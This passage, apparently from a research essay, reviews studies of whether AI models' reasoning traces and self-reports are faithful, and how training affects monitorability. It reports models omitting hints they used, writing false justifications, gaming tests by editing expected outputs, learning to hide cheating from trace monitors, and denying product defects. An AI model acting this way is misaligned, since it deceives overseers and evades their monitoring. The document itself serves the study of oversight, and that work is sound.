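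Anthropic repeated the test on two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues. The six kinds of hint included a user's or expert's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's formatting data, and a message presenting the answer as improperly obtained. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026).

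In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints, but *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that their traces disclosed this less than 2% of the time. According to Exame, the models often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers instead. A false justification is worse for an overseer than an omission, because a monitor that reads a plausible argument for an answer has less reason to look for another cause.

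A switch in the answer is good but imperfect evidence that the hint had an effect, since models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that this happened about 1% to 5% of the time, whereas their hints typically changed 10% to 30% of a reasoning model's answers. Suppose 3% of answers change by chance, and one in three of those lands on the hinted option. If 10% of answers switch to the hinted option when the hint is weak, about one in ten of those switches would be accidental, and the model would have no influence to disclose. This would lower the disclosure rate slightly but could not account for a rate of 25%.

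The definition of disclosure makes a much larger difference. Chua and Evans required the trace to describe how the hint affected the answer, not just repeat the hint. When the hint said that a Stanford professor favoured some option, DeepSeek R1 met this requirement in 59% of the cases where it switched its answer, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. But the rates varied greatly between hints. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", models that changed their answers almost never gave the user's doubt as the reason.

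Chua and Evans suspect that ordinary chat training lowers disclosure, because it often scores the written reasoning along with the answer. They had no access to developers' scoring models, so they used GPT-4o to score pairs of responses. It gave higher scores to the responses that left out the hint, which they call indirect evidence.

Young ran the largest of these experiments, testing 12 open models on 498 questions with Anthropic's six categories of hint. Five of the categories added text to the prompt, and the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times after those hints. Young measured disclosure in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. Separately, a program searched for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

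| What the hint told the model | Disclosed, according to the judge | Disclosed, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question mark this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
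| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor row shows how much the definition of disclosure matters. Nearly all the traces mention the professor, but the judge accepted only about half of them as showing that the answer was based on the professor's opinion. Overall, the judge counted 69.7% of the cases as disclosed, while the other method counted 82.6%. By the judge's count, disclosure ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size.

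DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 39% Anthropic found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge applied a broader definition of disclosure, and that the model may have changed between the two studies. A disclosure rate therefore applies only to the model, hints and definition used to measure it. Anthropic's 25% and 39% show that omission was common under its test conditions, but they don't measure how reliable reasoning traces are in general.

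Young's sixth hint added no text. He reordered the options so that the wrong answer he was promoting always came first, much as the most popular stockings were always on the right. The reordering changed an answer only 186 times, and he left this hint out of the comparison.

Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for phrases about the hint. These phrases appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the models had only been told to select an answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Whatever the cause, a user who saw only the answers would have missed most of the disclosures.

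### How a model added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own working with measurements of what happened inside it. The researchers approximated the model's internal computation with simpler units that people could label, and traced which units affected which. They then altered the corresponding activity in the model itself to see whether the output changed as predicted.

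When Haiku added 36 and 59, it used two routes at the same time. One estimated the rough size of the total, and the other worked out the last digit exactly, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

We would expect that reply if Nisbett and Wilson's theory of human reports also applied to language models. The schoolbook method is by far the most common explanation of addition in human writing, so it is the plausible answer to the question. The model had been adding, but not by the method it described.

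However, this case involves an explanation given after the fact, so it provides no evidence about reasoning traces. Haiku produced the 95 with no written working and described a method only when asked. If it had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", it could have used that text in its next step, and the schoolbook method might then have been a fair description of what it did. The case is also a single sum, and the researchers say their tracing method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

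### Why a trace may not be an explanation

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Fazl Barez, Tung-Yu Wu and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace does not by itself explain a model's answer. They rely partly on experiments like the ones above and partly on how transformers work. Each layer does many computations in parallel, as in the two routes to 95, while a trace is a single sequence of sentences. A trace would therefore have to leave out most of the computation, and ordinary training does not ensure that it keeps the parts that mattered.

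Barez and colleagues still think traces are useful for communicating with people and spotting misbehaviour, as their critics acknowledge in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025). But before anyone relies on a trace as an explanation, Barez and colleagues want researchers to verify it by changing something and checking whether the model responds as the trace implies.

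*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three things that can go wrong with a trace, each of which needs its own check. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, which researchers can detect by planting hints. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing, even though the words do not describe that computation. Researchers can test for this by cutting or corrupting the trace and checking whether performance suffers as expected. Or the model may carry information in its exact choice of words, in which case paraphrasing the trace without changing its apparent meaning would worsen performance. Davies and Bearman reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 and found that none reported a full set of such tests.

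### Traces shaped by a hint they never name

Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint experiments measure whether a model reports a known influence, but they argue that a trace that omits the influence is not necessarily unfaithful. It might be incomplete, as any short account of a large computation has to be.

In a repeat of the usual experiment on three small models from Meta and Google, at least 80% of the traces failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. In a further test of those traces, replacing the whole trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% in one. So the model had been using the text in at least those cases.

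They also measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the trace. The researchers took a question with and without the hint, along with the trace the model had written for each version, and combined them in new ways. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(hint, original trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

indirect effect = p(no hint, trace written after the hint) − p(no hint, original trace)

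Suppose the model gives the hinted answer with a probability of 10% without the hint or the trace that resulted from it. Adding only the hint raises the probability to 40%, and adding only the trace raises it to 35%. The hint's direct effect is then 30 percentage points, and its indirect effect through the trace is 25. The indirect effect would be zero if the answer were already fixed before the model wrote the trace.

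The hint about a professor had an indirect effect reliably above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces never named the professor. This effect was often about as large as the direct effect. When the hint gave the answer away in the formatting data, most of the effect was direct, which fits the suspicion that the models wrote those traces to justify an answer they already had.

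In the running example, suppose a colleague has left a comment in the code saying that the expected outputs are probably out of date. The agent reads it, writes an argument that the outputs must be wrong, and changes them. The argument could really have led to the edit, and the programmer could check it against the specification. But she would not learn that the comment had prompted the agent to look for such an argument, or that without the comment the agent might have repaired the program instead. Zaman and Srivastava's result therefore counts against the claim that traces are mere decoration, but it does not help an overseer learn about the comment's influence. Bürger and colleagues found much the same with the influence of patients' sex on diagnoses.

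Zaman and Srivastava's evidence for incompleteness is weaker. They sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses that followed the hint would also mention it. If *n* responses followed the hint and *c* of those mentioned it, the chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For Google's Gemma model and the professor hint, this came to nearly 0.9 with 16 attempts. For the other two models it stayed below 0.5, and for the other kinds of hint it hardly rose with more attempts. The researchers take the steep rise as a sign that a model often could have named the hint and simply didn't.

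But the measure is easy to satisfy. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be an 89% chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts. An overseer investigating a particular edit has only one trace, from the run that produced the edit. She could run the agent 15 more times and might find the comment mentioned. That would be a useful lead, but it would not show what happened in the original run.

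The estimate also relies on a language model to recognise mentions of the hint, and the model did this badly. According to hand-assigned labels, only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the traces that did. The researchers repeated some of their other tests using only traces with no hint-related words, and the conclusions held, but they did not report the same check for the estimates over repeated attempts.

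Another reply is that a planted hint is a small influence, since a model only has to copy a letter to follow it. An influence that small can easily affect an answer without appearing in the text, whereas a long sabotage plan would be much harder to leave out. So a 25% disclosure rate for hints does not mean that a monitor would miss three quarters of elaborate plots. It is better evidence about small biases, which could include the coding agent's preference for a quick pass over a proper repair.

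### Whether models can detect their own internal states

These experiments do not settle whether a model has access to its own workings that an observer lacks. Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024) with a design that fits Nisbett and Wilson's standard. They trained one model to predict features of its own behaviour, such as which of two options it would favour in a situation it had not faced. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour and had it make the same predictions. If the first model had no information about itself beyond what its behaviour shows, the second should have predicted that behaviour equally well.

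Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly about 49% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly about 32% of the time. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions tended to follow the new behaviour. The advantage held only on simple tasks, not on harder ones that involved longer answers. Predicting a choice also differs from knowing the reason for it. A model might predict its choice by privately running through the decision, just as someone can find out which dessert they would order by imagining the menu, without knowing why they prefer it.

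Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), also from Anthropic, tested whether models are aware of what is happening inside them at that moment. Lindsey first recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injected thought, identified the concept, and noticed it before its own output could have given the concept away.

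Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the pattern at the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 control trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice one. The true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3%, but that is well below 20%, so the model was not simply guessing that something had happened.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested intention more directly. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he also injected the matching concept into its activity at an earlier point in the conversation, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it. The model therefore seems to have consulted a trace of its earlier internal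 state, which would give it an advantage over someone who can only read the transcript. But it gave a false account once that state had been tampered with, rather like the people who defended the wrong photograph.

Lindsey describes these abilities as unreliable and highly dependent on context. An ability that works one time in five under the best conditions is not enough reason for an overseer to trust an agent's answer about why it edited a file. Still, it is evidence against the view that a model's reports about itself can only be guesses based on human writing.

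### Which reports the evidence concerns

The hint experiments are mainly about reasoning traces. They give an overseer good reason to doubt that a trace lists every influence on a decision, but less reason to doubt that the machine used the steps in it. Young's comparison also shows that the final answer a user reads may omit influences disclosed in the trace.

In the example of adding 36 and 59, the model explained itself after the fact, as people did in the studies with stockings, cords and photographs. Binder's and Lindsey's experiments asked direct, narrow questions about a simple choice or an injected concept, and their success rates apply only to questions of that kind. Nobody has shown that a model has the same advantage over an observer when it answers "Why did you do that?"

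Declared plans are the least studied part of this research. Binder's models came closest, since they described a choice before making it, but they were predicting small features of an answer rather than committing to a course of action. Moran's argument suggests that a declared plan might be more dependable than an explanation, because an agent can make the declaration true by keeping to it. The programmer can check whether her agent does this by comparing its declared plan with the log, without settling the dispute between Moran and Carruthers.

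## What training does to a machine's reports

How far a programmer can rely on the coding agent's reports also depends on what its developers rewarded in training. If reports affect the reward, training pushes them towards whatever the grader rates highly, which may not be the truth. Training does nothing to make reports informative when they never affect the reward, though they may be informative anyway.

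Suppose the developers notice that the agent's traces sometimes contain the sentence "I will change the test", and they start to penalise it. An attempt earns one point if the tests pass and loses half a point if the sentence appears. Repairing the program properly works only 40% of the time. With these invented numbers, the average rewards are:

| What the agent does | Reward before the penalty | Reward after the penalty |
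|---|---|---|
| Writes the sentence and edits the tests | 1 | 0.5 |
| Edits the tests without writing the sentence | 1 | 1 |
| Repairs the program | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Before the penalty, editing the tests earns the same reward with or without the sentence. Once the penalty applies, editing without the sentence earns the most, so training removes the sentence but leaves the edit. The agent need not plan to hide what it does, because traces that happen to omit the sentence score higher.

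The penalty would work better if the agent had to write the sentence in order to make the edit. Raising the penalty to 0.7 would then cut the reward for editing to 0.3, which is less than the reward for repairing the program. But changing an expected output takes very little reasoning, so the agent can easily do it without writing the sentence.

The developers could instead leave the trace out of the reward. Korbak and colleagues hoped that an unscored trace would keep admissions that the agent leaves out of its answer. But nothing in the reward then encourages the agent to include details that only a monitor needs, a weakness that Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Monitorability Is Trainable*.

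### Penalising a trace that reveals cheating

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested a penalty of this kind in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). In their coding tasks, flaws in the tests let a reasoning model earn a high reward without solving the problem. A second language model, used as a monitor, was much better at recognising the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning trace than when it saw only that model's actions and outputs.

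The researchers then let the monitor's verdict on the trace affect the reward. According to OpenAI's summary, which thezvi quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, this training may improve performance in the short run but does not remove all the misbehaviour. It can also teach the model to hide its intent, so that the model keeps cheating but its trace contains less evidence of it. OpenAI therefore recommended against putting strong pressure on the traces of its most advanced reasoning models.

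The same monitor can be useful or harmful depending on how developers use its findings. If the programmer learns from a trace that the agent edits test files, she can make those files read-only, which removes the shortcut without rewarding the agent for not reporting it. If she feeds the monitor's alarms into the reward, she trains the agent to avoid alarms, which it can do by changing either its behaviour or its trace.

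### Traces that graders saw by accident

According to The Decoder, OpenAI repeated in March 2026 that it would not put direct pressure on its frontier models' traces. Two months later, Micah Carroll and colleagues at the company disclosed in a post, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, that OpenAI had done so by mistake. Some of the language models that score attempts during training had been able to read the traces of the models they were scoring.

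A grader that can read an agent's trace can affect the trace even if the grader's instructions mention only the output. If it reads "I will change the test" and then gives the code a slightly lower mark, training slightly penalizes the agent for writing that sentence, although no developer chose to add a penalty.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier, larger mistake of the same kind at Anthropic, where a technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

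Carroll and colleagues concluded that the accident was unlikely to have done much damage, because access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and the models' results on the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the accident had not lowered the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

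Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for the tests to detect. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected traces, or about 15 of every million attempts overall, and the grader lowered its score only in those cases. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, while the average scores of both the grader and the model hardly changed.

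Whether so few attempts could teach a model anything depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps secret. The reviewer thinks the run may be so large that even a tiny fraction of it exceeds the training in most published experiments on the subject. Carroll and colleagues partly answered this with their own experiments, all but one of which used more affected samples than any of the released models had. The trace properties they measured did not change substantially. But a model might learn to leave out a rare admission faster than it learns to change its general style of reasoning.

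The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed such admissions at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, a monitor would probably still recognise a harmful act from the accompanying trace. In the running example, the trace might still show the plan to edit the tests but no longer include the occasional remark that passing tests is all that matters. Developers would then lose early evidence of a bad goal that had not yet led to a bad action.

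The reviewer adds that strictly separating traces from graders would not solve the whole problem. Developers sometimes train a new model on text written by an older one, and the new model may inherit the older one's uninformative traces. Training on outputs alone can also change traces, because the same network writes both.

### A wrong reward for the output

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, isolated this last effect. Earlier studies had found that traces became harder to read under pressure from a monitor, or when the reward for the trace conflicted with the reward for the output. Yan and Hewitt scored only the output, but with a misspecified reward, which is one given for something other than what the task asks for. Misspecification is hard to avoid on complex tasks because nobody can check every aspect of the work.

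Researchers trained two open models from OpenAI and one from Nvidia on three tasks. For each task, they trained one copy of the model with a correct reward and another with a misspecified one.

| Task | What the prompt asked for | What the misspecified reward paid for | How often the misspecified copy did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | An answer within a word limit | An answer over the limit | 100% |
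| Judging | Fair scores for two answers that people liked equally | A higher score for the answer from Google's Gemini | 93–100% |
| Coding | A program that passes all the tests | A program that passes some tests and fails others | 59–67% |

The copies with the correct reward never did these things on the length and judging tasks. They met the definition in 11% to 15% of cases on the coding task, where a program can fail some tests because of an unintentional mistake.

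A monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, read the traces and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task or something else. On average it flagged only 18% of the outputs in which a misspecified copy had followed the wrong reward. On the length task, the traces were mainly about how to stay within the limit, while the answers could be three times too long. On the coding task, some traces had shrunk to a few uninformative words. Others contained a draft of the program, which the monitor could check to find the fault.

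Yan and Hewitt explain this by the models' tendency to reason about what the prompt mentions. The trace mentioned a word limit because the prompt did, but the prompt didn't mention the reward, which the model could learn to satisfy without describing it. The failure did not depend on an open contradiction between the prompt and the reward. When the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, the monitor did somewhat worse on average, though it did better with one of the three models.

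Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor improved detection on the length and coding tasks. It made no difference on the judging task, where the traces rarely mentioned any preference for Gemini, so there was little for either monitor to detect.

These models are more like the coding agent than a model trained against a monitor is. A reward for passing tests is misspecified if the tests are incomplete or the agent can edit them. The agent could then learn to edit the tests while still writing in its trace about the program fault described in the programmer's instructions, even though nobody had penalised it for an honest trace.

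Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to work out what the reward really favours and teach the model to write that down:

1. Train the model once in the usual way, and save a sample of its outputs and their rewards from different stages.
2. Pick the five prompts whose outputs received the most varied rewards, and have another language model propose eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. Put each description into the prompt of an untrained copy, and keep the one that raises its reward the most.
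4. Train again from the beginning. Include the description in the prompt for half of the attempts, but update the model as if it had seen only the ordinary prompt.

The last step teaches the model to mention the reward without a reminder. After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of the outputs that followed the wrong reward, up from 18%. One trace on the coding task contained "We need to produce buggy solution".

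The detection rate alone is a poor measure, because a monitor could catch every output from the misspecified copy by flagging all outputs. One of Yan and Hewitt's overall scores multiplies the share of the misspecified copy's outputs that the monitor flags by the share of the correct copy's outputs that it doesn't flag. This score rose from 0.17 to 0.59. A stricter score, which also treats flagging the misspecified copy when it behaves well as an error, rose from 0.13 to 0.37.

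False alarms account for part of the remaining gap. On the judging task, the correct reward favoured a tie between the two answers. The description of that reward included an instruction to aim for a tie regardless of quality, and the monitor flagged traces that repeated it as suspicious. The method also requires a second training run and barely reduced the bad behaviour, which fell from 87% to 79% of outputs on average. A developer who has an accurate description of a faulty reward might do better to correct the reward. The trained traces are most useful when the developer can't correct it, or when nobody reads the description closely enough to notice the fault.

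### Rewarding a separate confession

Another way to deal with the original dilemma is to reward the honest report separately. In December 2025, OpenAI published a method called confession training. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes how Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues used it to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report, when asked, how it had broken its instructions or policies in its latest response.

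The confession comes after the main answer and is separate from it. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* outlines the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. The model performs a task as usual.
2. In about a quarter of cases, it then writes a report on whether it complied with OpenAI's policy, including any violations.
3. In those cases, training rewards the model for the honesty of the report and does not use its performance on the task.

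Separate rewards let the agent admit a fault without lowering its score for the task. Suppose the coding agent has edited the tests and would earn one point for passing them. If a single grader read both the work and the explanation, and took the point away whenever the agent admitted the edit, the agent would score higher by staying silent. With separate rewards, it keeps that point whatever it confesses, and earns another only if the confession is true. Training therefore rewards a true confession even when the work itself was dishonest.

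The grader awarding that point must be able to find out what the agent did. A log of changes is enough to detect an edited test file. For a subtle flaw in a long argument, the grader may have no evidence beyond the confession, and training could then reward confessions that merely sound frank. The arrangement would also fail if developers used the confessions to punish the agent in later training, because admitting the edit would again reduce its reward.

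*Split Personality Training* (2026) compares several ways of training models to report on themselves. It says that OpenAI's method, called confessions, rarely missed misbehaviour. OpenAI itself presented confessions as a proof of concept, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025). In another method, researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then also admitted to hidden goals in tests designed to make them conceal those goals. This is encouraging because developers can check a factual mistake much more easily than a hidden goal.

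An honest confession can still leave out whatever the model does not know. If the coding agent wrongly believes that the expected outputs are out of date, it will change them and honestly report that it broke no rule. If a colleague's comment in the code influenced the agent without it noticing, the confession will omit the comment too, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned the items' position. Confession training can make an agent more willing to disclose its plan, but it does not improve the agent's knowledge of what caused the plan.

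*Split Personality Training* raises a different objection, that confession training changes the same parameters the model uses for its ordinary work. Learning to confess could therefore make the model worse at its tasks, or force developers to trade ability against honesty. The paper proposes putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers can switch on and off. The adapter stays off while the model does the task, so training the reporter cannot affect the model's performance. Someone still has to check whether the reporter's account of the work is true.

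### Training for informative traces

Confessions leave the trace unchanged, whereas Anwar and colleagues try to improve it without telling the model what a monitor will look for. Researchers had already tried rewarding a model directly whenever a monitor judged its trace correctly, but the gains were limited and inconsistent, possibly because a verdict of right or wrong gives the model little guidance on how to change the trace. That earlier approach also requires developers to know in advance which kinds of misconduct to label.

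Their method relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the coding agent edits the tests in half of its runs and repairs the program in the other half. An observer who has read only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty about which it will do, as with a coin toss. The mutual information is one bit if the trace always names the agent's choice, and zero if every trace reads "I will get the tests to pass", which leaves the observer just as uncertain.

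For each prompt, the training process has the model write several traces, each followed by an output. It then calculates how probable each output would have been after its own trace and after the other traces. The reward for trace *i* is

r_i = (1 / length of o_i) × [log P(o_i | x, z_i) − log(average of P(o_i | x, z_k) over all the traces k)]

where x is the prompt, z_i the trace and o_i the output that followed it. Suppose that in one of four runs the agent edits the tests. Given the trace from that run, the model would have produced this output with a probability of 0.8, and given the other three traces, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.3, so the reward, before dividing by length, is the logarithm of 0.8/0.3, or about 0.98. If all four traces were equally vague and each gave a probability of 0.3, the reward would be the logarithm of 1, which is zero.

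Anwar and colleagues also cap the reward for the most informative quarter of the traces, so that training concentrates on the others. Even if the traces are informative on average, the few uninformative ones could be those that accompany misconduct.

They also limit how far the model may drift from its original behaviour once a trace is fixed:

maximise the reward r over the least informative 75% of traces, provided that the change in P(o | x, z) stays within a budget ε

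Without this limit, the model could make its traces predict its outputs by giving ordinary words new, private meanings, and a human reader would learn nothing from the traces. The limit discourages the model from changing what follows from a given piece of text, but the model can still change which traces it writes.

This method is on the risky side of the dilemma because the trace now affects the reward. But the reward depends on whether the trace predicts the output, not on whether a reader approves of either. An agent that writes "I will change the test" scores well if it then changes the test. The method also gives the model no information about any particular monitor that it might learn to evade.

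A trace can be informative in this sense and still be useless to a monitor, as Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) prove in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. The information that a trace carries about the output has two parts:

information about the output = information about the property the monitor wants to detect + information about everything else in the output

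A trace might predict a program's layout and variable names perfectly without indicating whether the program cheats. How much a monitor can gain from the trace is limited by the information the trace carries about the monitored property. If that information is I, measured with natural logarithms, then reading the trace as well as the prompt can raise even an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I). With I at 0.02, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. More information about the output as a whole therefore allows better monitoring but does not guarantee it, so experiments are needed to test whether monitoring improves.

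*Monitorability Is Trainable* starts with three models whose traces had become less informative for different reasons. One was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that the researchers had trained to keep its traces short. Another language model rated the traces from 0 to 4 for how completely and readably they set out the reasoning. On hard science questions, the combined score had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics problems, which the new training did not include, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

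The second model, with about seven billion parameters, had learned to cheat on small programming problems to pass the tests it could see, and to leave the cheating out of its trace. Held-out tests revealed when it had cheated.

| | Before the new training | With the limit on drift | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Correct programs | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
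| Cheating that the monitor flags | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Honest outputs that the monitor flags | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

Without the limit, the model cheated least, but it also solved far fewer problems, and the monitor wrongly flagged a fifth of its honest work. With the limit, the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, but there was much less of it. The number of outputs that cheated without being flagged fell from about 85 in 100 to about 17.

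The last model was a customer-service agent built on GPT-OSS-120B. Training on invented documents had led it to deny product defects and had made its reasons for doing so harder to read. Before the new training, it denied the defect in 55.6% of cases where there was one, and the monitor recognised 39.5% of those denials. Afterwards, it denied the defect in 24.5% of such cases, and the monitor recognised 93.1% of the denials. Undetected denials fell from about 34 in every 100 cases to about 2.

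In both models, training changed what the model did as well as what it wrote. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, in which the model behaves as before but its trace now exposes the behaviour, from replacement, in which both the trace and the behaviour change. By combining traces and outputs from before and after training, they found that most of the programming model's improvement was replacement. The trained model had begun to write traces that would have led the original model to correct code too. A developer would welcome this, but it makes the experiment less informative about whether training can get a model to disclose misconduct it continues to commit.

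The method also helped models with undamaged traces. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors read part of a trace and predicted whether the rest of the response would be safe. The better monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, rose from 64% to 75% on one set and by about five percentage points on each of the others. There is weaker evidence that the trained traces influenced the answers more. In the model with shortened traces, the share of traces containing at least one passage that clearly shifted the answer rose from 37% to at most 42%, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

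Researchers deliberately damaged all three models in the laboratory. Anwar and colleagues have not established whether the method repairs faults that arise naturally in stronger agents, or whether its benefits survive further training. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it is also investigating training that makes models easier to monitor without giving them a reason to obscure their reasoning. It lists confessions as one possible complement to reading traces.

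### How far models can control their traces

A model might also deliberately make its trace less informative, if it were able to. Controllability scores measure that ability. The usual test, CoT-Control, takes questions from existing benchmarks and adds an instruction about the trace, such as to write it entirely in lower case. A program can check whether the model followed the instruction.

Researchers from OpenAI and three universities introduced the test in March 2026. The Decoder reports scores from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%. In their final answers, models followed such instructions between 38% and 69% of the time. Telling a model that somebody was monitoring it raised its score by at most four percentage points. OpenAI considered the low scores good news, because a model that cannot keep its trace in lower case seems unlikely to be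 able to disguise a plan in it.

The scores of OpenAI's later models are much higher. For traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word, the system card gives these figures:

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Such a comparison has to use traces of the same length because long traces are harder to control. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.3% in March, but on traces of 10,000 characters, which would be about twice as long as these in ordinary English, so its score can't be used as an earlier point in the series. Astra's increase appears across all eight kinds of instruction and all three sets of questions that OpenAI reports.

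OpenAI has not explained the increase. The March study found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability more than tenfold, whereas Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning. The company is fairly confident that significant direct grading of traces did not cause the rise, and quite confident that changes to the architecture did not. It found that controllability rose together with the ability to do tasks without a written trace, which its November study of the training process also measured.

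A high score on the test is not evidence of deceit. The model follows a user's instruction, as developers train it to do, and nobody is misled. An agent that can write its trace in lower case may still state there that it is about to change the expected outputs. According to The Decoder, the researchers who designed the test think an ideal one would also examine whether models with bad goals of their own can manipulate their traces to serve those goals.

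A trace can be unreliable even when its controllability is low. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest controllability score, yet in Anthropic's experiment it usually failed to mention the hints it had used. Yan and Hewitt's models wrote misleading traces because of how they were trained. Nobody had asked them to alter a trace, and they did not need any skill at controlling one.

Higher controllability removes one of the overseer's reasons for confidence. A developer could argue that GPT-5.5 Thinking would probably fail to reshape its trace even if it tried. For Astra, the developer needs evidence about when the model reshapes its trace, which requires tests that compare its traces with what it did.

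## What reports add to a record of actions

After seeing only the coding agent's edit to the tests, the programmer estimated a 24% probability that it had the suspect goal of making the tests pass by any means. Suppose she now searches the reasoning trace for an incriminating passage, such as a remark that changing the expected outputs would be quicker than finding the fault. She can treat what she finds as another observation in inverse planning if she has some idea how often an agent with each goal would write such a passage.

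Suppose an agent with the suspect goal writes such a passage in half of the runs in which it edits tests. An agent that wants to fix the bug does so in 1% of them, perhaps as a thought it then rejects. These numbers are also imaginary. If she finds the passage, the products are 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12 for the suspect goal and 0.76 × 0.01 = 0.0076 for the innocent one, so the probability of the suspect goal rises to 94%. If she doesn't find one, the products are 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12 and 0.76 × 0.99 = 0.75, and the probability falls to 14%.

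The table repeats the calculation for agents that are less candid.

| How often an agent with the suspect goal writes an incriminating passage | Probability of the suspect goal if she finds one | Probability if she finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 14% |
| 5% | 61% | 23% |
| 2% | 39% | 24% |

A damning passage is strong evidence as long as honest agents write one much more rarely than dishonest ones do. A clean trace is good evidence only if the agent is candid, and the observer has to estimate its candour from something other than the trace, such as tasks on which she already knows that it cheated. The bottom row is plausible, since the models that Anthropic rewarded for following misleading hints disclosed doing so in less than 2% of cases.

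The calculation assumes that the text and the edit are independent for a given goal. That may be wrong, because an agent careful enough to keep its purpose out of the trace may also choose a less conspicuous edit. The logs would then be least informative when the traces contain no sign of the agent's purpose.

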